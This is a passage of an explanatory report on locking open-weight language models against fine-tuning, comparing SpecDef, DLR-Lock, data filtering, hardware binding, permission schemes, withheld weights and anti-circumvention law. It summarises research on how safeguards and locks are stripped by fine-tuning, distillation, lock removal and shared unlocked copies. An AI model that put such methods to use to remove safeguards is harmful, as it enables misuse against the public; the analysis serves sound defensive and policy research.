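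### Why SpecDef breaks quantization

People quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. A simple 8-bit format stores each number in a matrix as a whole number between −127 and 127, multiplied by a shared scale. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and rounding it to 8 bits changes no entry by more than one percent.

Stretching the larger singular value 1,000-fold gives the rows (1,500.5, 1,499.5) and (1,499.5, 1,500.5). All four numbers now round to 127 times the scale. This removes the small differences between them, and with them the matrix's entire effect in its second direction. The layer that SpecDef inserts to undo the stretch has rows (0.5005, −0.4995) and (−0.4995, 0.5005). Rounding makes these numbers equal in size, which erases the layer's effect in the first direction. Together, the two rounded matrices turn every input into zero.

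Rosati and colleagues report that quantizing a locked model immediately destroyed its numerical stability. They tested quantization as an attack, so they counted the failure in the lock's favour, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to quantize the model to run it on a laptop.

The problem may occur even at precisions above 8 bits. Developers commonly publish language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that would round 1,500.5 to 1,504 and 1,499.5 to 1,496. That rounding is too coarse for the correction in this example to work. Benchmark scores in the SpecDef tests held up even with *α* at one billion, but by the same reasoning, the altered matrices would need far more than 16 bits at that setting. Storing them at 32 or 64 bits would double or quadruple their size.

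This side effect also gives people who don't want to train the model a reason to remove the lock. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage models for easier use accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Such groups would have to remove the stretch before they could offer small copies of a SpecDef model, so every copy they published would be unlocked.

### The extra size

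The inserted layers also take up space. Locking every layer more than doubled the size of the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, from 0.72 to 1.75 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That model is close in size to the median download in 2025, which had 406 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues. Locking only a few matrices adds much less.

The developer could probably avoid most of the growth. If the lock stretches 25 directions, the inserted layer changes the signal only in those directions. For a signal of width 4,096, the developer could describe that change with 25 × 4,096 = 102,400 numbers instead of a full matrix of 16.8 million. However, the more compact layer might behave differently in training and weaken the lock.

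### Depth and running speed in DLR-Lock

The developer can make a DLR-Lock model run faster by giving it fewer, wider layers, but these also need less memory to train.

The table shows this trade-off for Qwen3-8B. Sakamoto and colleagues measured the running times while the model read about 32,000 tokens at once, and the table gives them as multiples of the original model's time. The last column uses their count of stored values to compare each replacement network's training memory with the original block's.

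| Depth | Running time, texts of 1,024 tokens | Running time, texts of 32,768 tokens | Training memory per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 2.35 | 1.22 | 31 |
| 71 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 16 |
| 35 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 8 |
| 17 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 4 |

With 17 layers, ordinary users barely notice the lock in these conditions, but training needs only 4 times as much memory for the block. With 143 layers, it needs 31 times as much, but the running time on short texts is more than double what it is with 17.

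A shallow lock raises the number of tokens that fine-tuning needs about as much as a deep one does, and attackers can avoid most of a deep lock's extra memory use by recomputing values. Unless the longer training steps deter people from fine-tuning, a developer has little reason to impose the deepest lock on everyone who runs the model.

### A hypothetical balance of costs and benefits

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that few studies measure the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. The figures in this example are therefore invented.

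Suppose 1,000 people want to fine-tune a model for harmless purposes in a year, and ten want to fine-tune it to cause harm. Each job costs $200. Half of the harmless users would gain $600 from the result, and the other half would gain $2,000. Four of the malicious users would spend up to $500, and the other six would spend several thousand dollars. A lock that makes fine-tuning five times as expensive raises the price of every job to $1,000.

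The 500 harmless users with less to gain give up, and each loses the $400 by which the result would have exceeded its cost. The other 500 go ahead and pay $800 more. Harmless users therefore lose

500 × $400 + 500 × $800 = $600,000.

The lock costs $600,000 and stops four of the ten malicious users, so it prevents more harm than it costs if each of those four would have done more than $150,000 of damage. It prevents $4 million of damage if they would have done $1 million each, but only $80,000 if they would have done $20,000 each.

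The example so far assumes that every job costs the same before locking. But removing safeguards takes few training steps, so the malicious jobs might cost only $2 each. A factor of 5 would raise that to $10, which would deter none of the malicious users, and the harmless users would still lose $600,000. To deter the four malicious users who would spend up to $500, the developer would need a factor above 250. No harmless job would then be worth doing, and the harmless users' loss would rise to $1.1 million.

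The result changes again if users can share the cost of removing the lock. In the earlier example, malicious jobs cost $200 and do $1 million of damage each. Suppose that removing the lock costs $10,000, the same as 50 of these jobs, a ratio Sakamoto and colleagues measured for Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody would pay that to save $800 on one job, but 13 harmless users could save money by splitting the bill. The more harmless fine-tuning a lock obstructs, the more people have a reason to pay for its removal.

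If somebody shares an unlocked copy after one month and the jobs are spread evenly over the year, the lock prevents about $333,000 of harm instead of $4 million. Even this assumes that the malicious users do not simply wait. The harmless users' losses would shrink in the same proportion if they all switched to the shared copy. But a hospital may have rules against using weights from an unknown source, while a malicious user is less likely to care. If half of the harmless users' losses continue for the remaining eleven months, the total cost is

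$50,000 for the first month + $275,000 afterwards + $10,000 for removing the lock = $335,000.

The lock now costs slightly more than it prevents, because its benefit has ended and part of its cost has not.

The example leaves out the cost of running the model. If users together spend $10 million a year running it, a 4 percent slowdown could add $400,000, which is comparable to the losses from fine-tuning. The example also leaves out the lock's benefit of stopping well-meaning users from accidentally weakening safeguards.

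A single factor also describes SpecDef poorly, because the lock can hinder a harmless user who follows a standard recipe far more than it hinders an informed attacker.

### Whether a locked model is still open

A locked model is arguably still open, because people can run it on their own hardware without sending private data to the developer, move it between platforms, test its behaviour and keep using it if the developer withdraws support. They can also adapt it to some extent without training, for example by putting a hospital's guidelines into the prompt. The many people who only run models lose little, as long as the lock doesn't reduce quality or raise running costs.

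One objection to locking is that a model nobody can adapt is open in name only. Özcan and colleagues define open-weight models as ones whose parameters people can download and freely modify and fine-tune, so a locked model meets only half of their definition. They think developers already often overstate openness by calling a model open while withholding its training data and code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists a desire for greater control over how AI is designed as one reason open models have succeeded, and a locked model offers less of that control.

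People who never train a model often run one that somebody else has fine-tuned. A lock on the base model would reduce their choice too, even if it left the base model's own answers unchanged. So the download figures, which show how common running models is, support the first view less than they seem to.

How much a lock hurts legitimate users depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have kept the weights private, a locked release gives users portability and privacy they would not have had. If the developer would have published the weights anyway, the lock takes away fine-tuning and may also make the model larger or slower.

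## Other ways to limit what open-weight models can be trained to do

Model locking leaves a model's knowledge in place and is meant to stop people from building on it. A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, restrict who can run it, or keep the weights private.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning quickly restores knowledge that a developer has suppressed, because much of it remains in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning hazardous biology at all by removing documents about it before pretraining. Their filter has two stages:

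1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. The filter keeps any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which settles about 92 percent of cases.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that resemble the hazardous ones.

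Running the classifier took less than one percent of the compute used for training. For the strictest version, the group skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list caught, including many harmless documents. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

The group found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. But the models were weak for their size, because the group trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology. Filtering might reduce the general ability of a stronger model.

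The group attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the documents that had supplied the keywords, about 305 million tokens over two passes. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences the group added after pretraining. But the attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training soon defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals for harmful text. A hospital could therefore train a filtered model on its own records without accidentally restoring what the developer had removed, and there would be no lock to stop it.

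The main weakness of filtered models is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. They point out that someone who can find the right abstract can also read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues observe that experts search for information better than novices do, and that nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it.

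Filtering also seems to limit what a model knows but not tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing such facts. Filtering would therefore not have stopped the attack that removed SmolLM2's safeguards in ten steps. A filtered model without safeguards may agree to help but get the biology wrong.

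Filtering also does not always work. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace's team found it ineffective for gpt-oss, and that other researchers had little success using it on narrow scientific topics. It is also unclear how a filter could separate knowledge for attacking computer systems from knowledge for defending them.

### How much training fills the gap

Rosati and colleagues put a strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model through the relearning test they used on nine other defences. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it reached only 48 percent after all 510 steps, short of the 60 percent target, whereas the other defences failed within about 70 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed the target after 126 steps on average, compared with 66 for TAR, the next most durable defence.

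The difference between 126 steps and 10,000 probably comes largely from differences between the tests. Rosati and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark itself, while O'Brien and colleagues trained it on scientific papers. Always choosing the longest answer on the benchmark scores 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues used a version without the most guessable questions. In Rosati and colleagues' test, the filtered model's score rose from 41 percent before the attack to above the 50 percent that the unfiltered model scored without one. Some of that gain may therefore come from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from learning biology.

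Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full fine-tuning run of the Deep Ignorance attack took about ten processor-hours, or $50, and treats such a run as enough to recover the lost performance.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a weak barrier and argue that training data may be a stronger one. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. They don't know how much of such material an attacker would need.

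Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where suitable data are easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text, and removed viral proteins from the training data. In the largest model, with three billion parameters, filtering made predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins clearly less accurate and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the loss in accuracy was in a single family of viruses.

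Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of processor time. Pretraining on 315 billion tokens took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, at least 240 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The sequences came from a standard protein database, so they would have been fairly easy to get.

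### Filtering words and training against them

Two other groups have tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. This removes a medical sentence from an otherwise unrelated article and keeps the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

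Teaching a filtered model the missing medicine after release is far easier than you might expect from the factor of 7,000, which describes how little the model knows at release. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They compared both kinds of filtering with RMU, an unlearning method applied after document filtering, and with their own method. The figures are in millions of tokens.

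| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER removes the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that raises the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. In the largest model, an attacker needed 20 times as many tokens as with document filtering alone, with little effect on general text. Predictions of correct answers in biology, the subject closest to medicine, got somewhat worse.

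The improvement with size is encouraging, but the absolute amounts of training are tiny. Training a model of 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly a minute on one H100. The target is also fairly easy to reach, since a model can get better at predicting medical text just by picking up its vocabulary and style. On medical questions, the DETER model still scored lower than the document-filtered one even after a much longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous knowledge.

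### Binding a model to hardware

Hardware binding restricts where a model runs. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues describe two versions, hard and soft locking.

Hard locking encrypts or scrambles the weights with a key derived from physical properties of the approved device. The strength of the lock depends on how many keys are possible. A key based on the processor's timing has less than 20 bits of randomness, or at most about a million possible keys. Clifford and colleagues report that testing each key takes 1.3 seconds for a small image classifier, so one machine could try them all in no more than 16 days. A key based on the initial state of a chip's memory has more than 256 bits of randomness, which makes trying every key infeasible, but current firmware doesn't support it.

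Soft locking trains the model to work well in one hardware configuration and badly in another. For example, one classifier was 90 percent accurate with 16-bit numbers and 28 percent with 8-bit integers. The method failed when the two number formats were too similar. Training a model to work with 8-bit integers but not with an 8-bit floating-point format cut its accuracy with the integers by 41 points.

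A soft lock mostly just slows down unapproved users. Clifford and colleagues found that ordinary hardware could imitate the approved configuration and run a language model a little over half as fast. Retraining the locked model took about as much compute as the original training and didn't always restore its performance. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes partly broke the lock.

In these tests, the attacker has the file but no approved device. If an approved device restores the weights in ordinary memory, its owner can copy or fine-tune them, so limiting training would also require hardware that hides the weights from its owner.

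Users would have to buy approved equipment and could no longer move the model freely between machines. Casper and colleagues don't count such a release as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the model independently. They also warn that requiring specialised hardware could exclude people with few resources.

### Asking the owner's permission

The *OML* proposal requires permission for each input instead of an approved device. The user sends the model's owner a code computed from the input, such as a cryptographic commitment, and receives a token valid only for that input. The model answers normally if it receives this token and poorly otherwise.

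A simple check at the start of the program would not work, because a user with the whole program could delete it. *OML* therefore considers ways to weave the check into the model's calculations:

- **Obfuscation** makes the program hard to understand. It adds almost no running cost but offers no proven security.
- **Secure hardware** decrypts and runs the model inside a protected part of the processor, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer.
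- **Homomorphic encryption** lets the user's computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and only the owner can decrypt the result. It has the best security guarantees but makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

OML 1.0, the version that developers could use today, is meant to detect unauthorised use rather than prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, then sends those questions to public services. If a service fails to report 10 percent of its queries, the chance that it escapes detection after 50 secret questions is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. In tests on a model with about seven billion parameters, training it on roughly 1,000 such questions had little effect on its other answers. When there were no more than 2,000 questions, at least half still produced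 their secret responses after ordinary fine-tuning.

Detection of this kind can help enforce a licence, but it can't catch someone who runs or trains the model in private. A system that forced users to get the owner's permission would make them much less independent. The model would stop working offline, and the owner could refuse a request, raise the price or go out of business. The user's data might stay private, but the owner would still learn how often the user runs the model.

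### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation remains possible under every lock on training, and *OML* includes a proof that it also remains possible under permission systems. A user who collects enough authorised answers can train a substitute that needs no permission. The number of answers that guarantees success grows with the inverse square of the error the user will accept, so halving that error takes up to four times as many answers.

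*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* presents a method that tries to make a model's outputs less useful for training another model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the order of the scores contains more information than the top choice alone. Asked for the capital of France, a model might rank "Paris" first, "Lyon" well below it and "banana" near the bottom. A second model trained on these scores learns that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "banana". After Teacher Scrambling, the first model might still answer "Paris" but rank "banana" above "Lyon".

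In the tests, models distilled from a scrambled teacher did worse than models trained with label smoothing, which needs no teacher. It uses the known correct answers and spreads a small amount of probability evenly over the alternatives, so the scrambled scores were worse than no information about how the alternatives compare.

This protects the scores better than the answers, because a useful model has to choose good answers, and an attacker can collect those and ignore the rest. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict for models offered as a service, where more useful outputs can make a model easier to imitate.

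An attacker who has the weights can also copy a locked and scrambled model block by block, without using its final scores. Sakamoto and colleagues used block-by-block copying to make DLR-Lock. The attacker's copy would still produce scrambled scores, but it might be as easy to fine-tune as an ordinary model.

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation either. According to the forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, Anthropic published evidence in February 2026 that Chinese developers of open-weight models had distilled its private ones. But a company that runs its own model can limit queries and change what users see. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts defences that act on outputs into three types: altering the outputs, adding misleading data and giving out less information. The developer of an open-weight model has to build any such defence into the weights.

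### Keeping the weights private

The most direct way to control training is to withhold the weights and offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, and the company trains and runs the model on its own servers. The company can inspect the data and test the new model, so it can refuse harmful projects while still allowing legitimate ones, such as a hospital's.

This control is imperfect because detecting deliberately disguised harmful data is still an open problem, according to Casper and colleagues, and researchers in some of the studies they cite removed safeguards through fine-tuning services. Customers such as the hospital also have to send their records to another company, accept whatever training options the service offers, and hope that the company doesn't change or discontinue the model.

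A developer can also release a model in stages, perhaps starting with selected testers, then opening a public service and publishing the weights last. The developer can still fix problems found before the weights are published. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company offering a fine-tuning service as one of these stages would typically not want to restrict the data customers use. Without restrictions, customers have little reason to disguise what they are doing, so the company can see what people are likely to do with the open model.

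Delaying the release of one model's weights has a limited effect, because another developer may soon release a similar open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best private ones by six to twelve months.

Split deployment is a compromise in which users run most of the model and the company keeps some layers on its server. Generating each token then requires communication with the server, which slows the model down. Attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small, and nobody knows how much of a large model a company would have to withhold to prevent this.

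### Which measures combine well

Data filtering is the most promising method to combine with the others because its effect survives copying. If the original model never learned hazardous biology, a distilled copy won't contain that knowledge either. An attacker would still have to find the data and train the model on it.

However, an attacker who knows about the lock can remove it before teaching the model what the filter left out, so the compute needed to overcome the two defenses adds up rather than multiplies. Suppose that teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge takes 10 GPU-hours, that a lock multiplies this by five, to 50, and that removing the lock takes 20. An attacker who removes the lock first needs only 30 GPU-hours in total. Once somebody shares an unlocked copy, everyone else needs only 10. A lock would also prevent legitimate virologists from teaching the model what the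 filter removed, though they could still put the information in the prompt.

Experiments support two other combinations. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering with circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, training against medical text worked much better with document filtering than without it. Staged release complements all of these because the developer can try to break the safeguards before publishing the weights. But if a filter fails this testing, the developer may have to pretrain the model again to fix it.

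Other combinations make little sense, such as adding a general lock to an immunized model. Immunization aims to keep harmless fine-tuning possible, and the lock would take that benefit away. Adding a lock can even weaken the existing protection, as when a weak SpecDef lock made a model protected by Representation Noising much easier to attack.

The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What it restricts | Who bears the cost | Best evidence | Main limit |
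|---|---|---|---|---|
| General locks | All further training | Everyone who fine-tunes, and sometimes everyone who runs the model | Sakamoto and colleagues: at least 6.4 times the computation to fine-tune a small model on Wikipedia text | One person can remove the lock and share the result |
| Selective resistance | Training on chosen harmful data | Developers, who need harmful examples, and safety researchers | Nguyen and colleagues: 1 percent harmful answers after five epochs of attack, against 43 percent with TAR | Longer training, higher learning rates or unforeseen data |
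| Data filtering | What the model knows at release | Developers, and legitimate users in the filtered field | O'Brien and colleagues: resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Users can supply the information in training or in the prompt |
| Hardware binding | Where the model runs | Users, who need approved devices | Clifford and colleagues: a classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 28 percent in an unapproved format | Imitation of approved hardware, and copying by approved users |
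| Withheld weights | All access except through the developer | Users, who lose privacy and independence, and the developer, who runs the service | Casper and colleagues: OpenAI could withdraw a faulty GPT-4o update but not copies of gpt-oss | Distillation and disguised training data |

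## Locks in law and policy

If one person removes a lock and shares the unlocked model, anyone can get it, so a developer might look to the law to deter that person. A 2025 workshop paper by Rosati and colleagues illustrates how training locks could help govern AI by comparing them with digital rights management (DRM), the technical measures publishers use to restrict copying of films, music and books. DRM is often easy to break, but many countries make breaking it illegal.

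### How the law backs weak locks

Copy-protected video cassettes are a close parallel to a locked model. Film studios added a signal to their cassettes that disrupted a video recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming picture. The film played normally, but a copy came out badly distorted. This worked only on recorders that responded to the signal, so in 1998 the US Congress required new consumer VHS recorders to respond to it.

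That rule is part of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Makers of other electronic products don't have to design them to respond to any particular protection. For those products, the section relies on three bans:

- **Breaking access controls.** Nobody may circumvent a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work.
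- **Supplying tools to break access controls.** Nobody may make or offer a product or service that is designed mainly for this purpose, has little other commercial use or is marketed for it.
- **Supplying tools to break rights controls.** The same limits apply to tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies or adaptations.

Section 1201 doesn't ban breaking a rights control, so someone who does so for their own use is liable only if they also infringe the copyright or break some other law.

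The European Union's counterpart is Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, which requires member states to act against both circumvention and the supply of tools for it. The article covers measures that restrict any use the copyright owner has not authorised, so it also applies to breaking rights controls. A separate directive on computer programs targets only tools whose sole purpose is circumvention.

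### Whether these laws cover a training lock

Section 1201 protects only works under copyright. Its ban on breaking access controls doesn't apply to a lock on Shakespeare's plays, for example, because they are in the public domain (Stoel Rives, *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*).

Peter Henderson, who also led the 2022 work on self-destructing models, and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that US copyright probably does not cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a developer chooses only the data and the training method, and the training process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional. Locking a model probably would not make its weights copyrightable, since the choice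 of which singular values to stretch is functional too.

The best counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of a computer program, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, which weights are not. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, because developers mostly gather the data automatically and rarely own it. They cite scholars who see similar problems in Canadian and EU law.

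Even if copyright covered weights, most training locks don't control access to them. Under section 1201, an access control must require information or a process, applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can access the work. Anyone who downloads a SpecDef or DLR-Lock model can read every weight and run the model without asking permission. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about openly shared weights in general. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a US appeals court ruled against a printer company whose software blocked rival cartridges. Anyone who bought a printer could read that software from its memory, so the cartridge check did not control access to it.

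Locks with keys fit the definition better. The image classifiers locked by Sutton and colleagues work properly only when the input contains a secret patch, and the language models built by El Feghali and colleagues provide some information only to users with the key. The PMP mask fits less well, because users need it only for better fine-tuning.

The rules on rights controls fit a training lock more naturally, since a fine-tuned model is arguably an adaptation. But they too require a copyrighted work, and they ban only tools, so someone who unlocked a model on their own computer would not break them. Sharing an unlocked copy does the most damage to a lock, but the copy isn't obviously a tool. Distillation is the main way to undo DLR-Lock, but developers use it for many other purposes, so a court would be unlikely to treat distillation software as a circumvention tool.

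A developer might also argue that the lock protects copyrighted texts the model has memorised. Henderson and Lemley observe that similar claims about safety guardrails would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies over training data. Copyright owners already use section 1201 in such disputes. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) describes several recent suits that include circumvention claims, such as UMG Recordings' suit against the music generator Suno. An AI company that persuaded a court to read section 1201 broadly could strengthen the claims against itself.

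Computer-hacking law gives developers little more protection. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people with lawful access to a computer system don't commit a hacking offence merely by using it in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing safeguards from a downloaded model isn't hacking, because the developer has already given the user the whole model.

### What a ban could achieve

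Legislators could ban the breaking of training locks, whether or not the weights are under copyright. The effects might resemble those of the existing ban on breaking DVD encryption. In 1999, programmers published DeCSS, a program that broke that encryption. Film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine that had posted it, and won in 2000. The judge rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to count as effective, and similar reasoning could help developers of weak training locks. But the program kept circulating. The studios had more success against companies that sold copying software openly, obtaining court orders against 321 Studios in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009.

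A ban on removing training locks would probably work unevenly, because hospitals would be much more likely than anonymous attackers to obey it. The ban would therefore add more to the burden locks place on legitimate users than to the protection they give against malicious ones. It could still slow the spread of unlocked copies, since sites such as Hugging Face might take them down. That matters when the number of people who misuse a model depends on how easy it is to get an unlocked copy.

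Criminal penalties might not apply to people who share models for free. According to *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, US prosecutors who charge someone with breaking an access control must prove that the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

### Researchers who break locks

Developers learn that a lock is weak from research on breaking it, so a ban that deterred such research could leave weak locks undetected. Section 1201 has several exemptions that might apply. One covers reverse engineering to make computer programs work together. Another covers encryption research, if the researcher obtained the work lawfully, needed to break the protection and first tried in good faith to get permission. A third covers security testing with the consent of the computer's owner or operator.

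Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions. The Librarian adopted more than two dozen in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), but refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, such as whether they are biased. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who explained that such research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

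This refusal was partly good news for researchers, because the Copyright Office decided that several common methods, including prompts that get around a model's safeguards, don't count as circumvention (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*). Henderson and Lemley report that the Office took the same view of fine-tuning that avoids guardrails. Someone who fine-tunes a locked model to test it therefore seems fairly safe legally at present.

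That protection would weaken if courts accepted the analogy with DRM. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking DRM or encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. A researcher might then be allowed to unlock a model to look for security flaws, but not to study whether fine-tuning makes it biased. Temporary exemptions also cover only circumvention itself. A laboratory that received one could unlock a model but could not rely on the exemption to share its unlocking software with another laboratory.

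### Supporting a licence

Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had tried to enforce such terms by seeking damages or a court order. An ordinary open-source licence works because anyone who breaks it loses permission to copy the software. If copyright doesn't cover weights, users don't need that permission. A contract could still bind the person who accepted it, but not somebody who gets the model from a third party, and people regularly re-upload models under different licences.

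A lock is part of the model file, so it obstructs even people who never saw the licence. However, a general lock also obstructs permitted projects, and it doesn't prevent forbidden uses that need no training, such as writing propaganda with the released model. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. A lock would be poorly suited to that case, since Rosati and colleagues don't expect even a costly lock to stop a state.

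A lock might be more useful as a way to get people to sign a contract. The developer could give the key, or the original weights, only to organisations that agreed to specific terms. It would then know who could fine-tune the model cheaply, and could sue a customer who leaked the key. Trade-secret law might help too, as long as customers had to keep the key secret. But Henderson and Lemley note that US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, so it would not stop someone who worked out how to unlock the published weights.

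They also see good reasons for courts to refuse to enforce many AI licence terms. Such terms can discourage research, restrict competition and give companies control over material that copyright leaves free. They are more sympathetic to terms against harmful uses than to terms against competing products, but would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. The same concerns apply to a lock, with the added problem that it takes effect without a court deciding whether the restriction is reasonable. A company could present a lock as a safety measure when the main purpose was to protect the company's own fine-tuning service.

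### Liability for harm

Rosati and colleagues mention avoiding liability as a motive for using locks for safety. Someone who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A lock could be evidence of care, especially where a well-meaning customer might weaken a model's refusals by accident.

It is less clear that a developer would be careless not to use a lock. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a lock would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The expected benefit is $200,000 a year. Applying SpecDef takes seconds, so the lock looks worthwhile if the court counts only the developer's expense. If the lock also costs harmless users $600,000 in lost fine-tuning and the court counts that loss,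 leaving the lock out looks reasonable.

Causation may be the harder part for the person suing to prove. If the attacker could have easily removed a lock, or used an unlocked model instead, the missing lock made no difference. A developer might also be worse off with a badly tested lock than with none, since a weak SpecDef setting can make harmful fine-tuning faster.

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. A lock could help a little, because removing it usually takes a deliberate step and would therefore be evidence that whoever removed it meant to change the model. But someone who only used a copy unlocked by a stranger might not know that it had ever been locked.

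### Certifying a lock by testing it

A court or regulator would need a way to judge whether a lock works. Rosati and colleagues describe the trial runs a developer uses to tune SpecDef as part of a "certification" process, but they leave open what result should count as a pass and who should decide.

A certificate would need many more runs than a research paper. With only three runs at each learning rate, as in the main SpecDef tests, an attack with a 63 percent chance of success would fail all three times in about 5 percent of cases (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To be 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below 1 percent, a tester would need 299 failures in a row at the same setting, and even then an attacker who fails can try again.

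More test runs do not show whether a lock resists methods that nobody tested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cautions against relying too heavily on current methods for making safeguards durable. A useful certificate would therefore be narrow, stating, for example, that fine-tuning with a named optimiser, at learning rates within a stated range, did not restore a certain ability within 5,000 steps.

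Such a statement could be valuable in the safety setting, where most users follow standard recipes. It would suit the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" approach, which Özcan and colleagues describe as combining a precise claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. In the security setting, the certificate would have to report the cost of the best known way to remove the lock. A new attack could suddenly make the certificate obsolete, and although the developer could then withdraw it, the released weights would remain available.

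### What official bodies and researchers recommend

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), members of its safeguards team give best-guess ratings to a range of techniques. They pick out two as especially important: curating the training data, to reduce the risk of releasing a model, and full-access audits, to measure that risk. In these audits, outside testers receive the weights and can fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it might become.

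The team is less impressed by existing fine-tuning methods meant to resist tampering, which people can undo in minutes with a few dozen training examples. It considers better methods a major research goal. It also sees some value in filters that users can switch off, because these still protect against accidents and unskilled misuse. The same reasoning supports using a lock for safety, as long as nobody mistakes it for security.

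A lock can hide how dangerous the underlying model is, so a sensible policy would require the developer to give auditors both the original and the locked weights.

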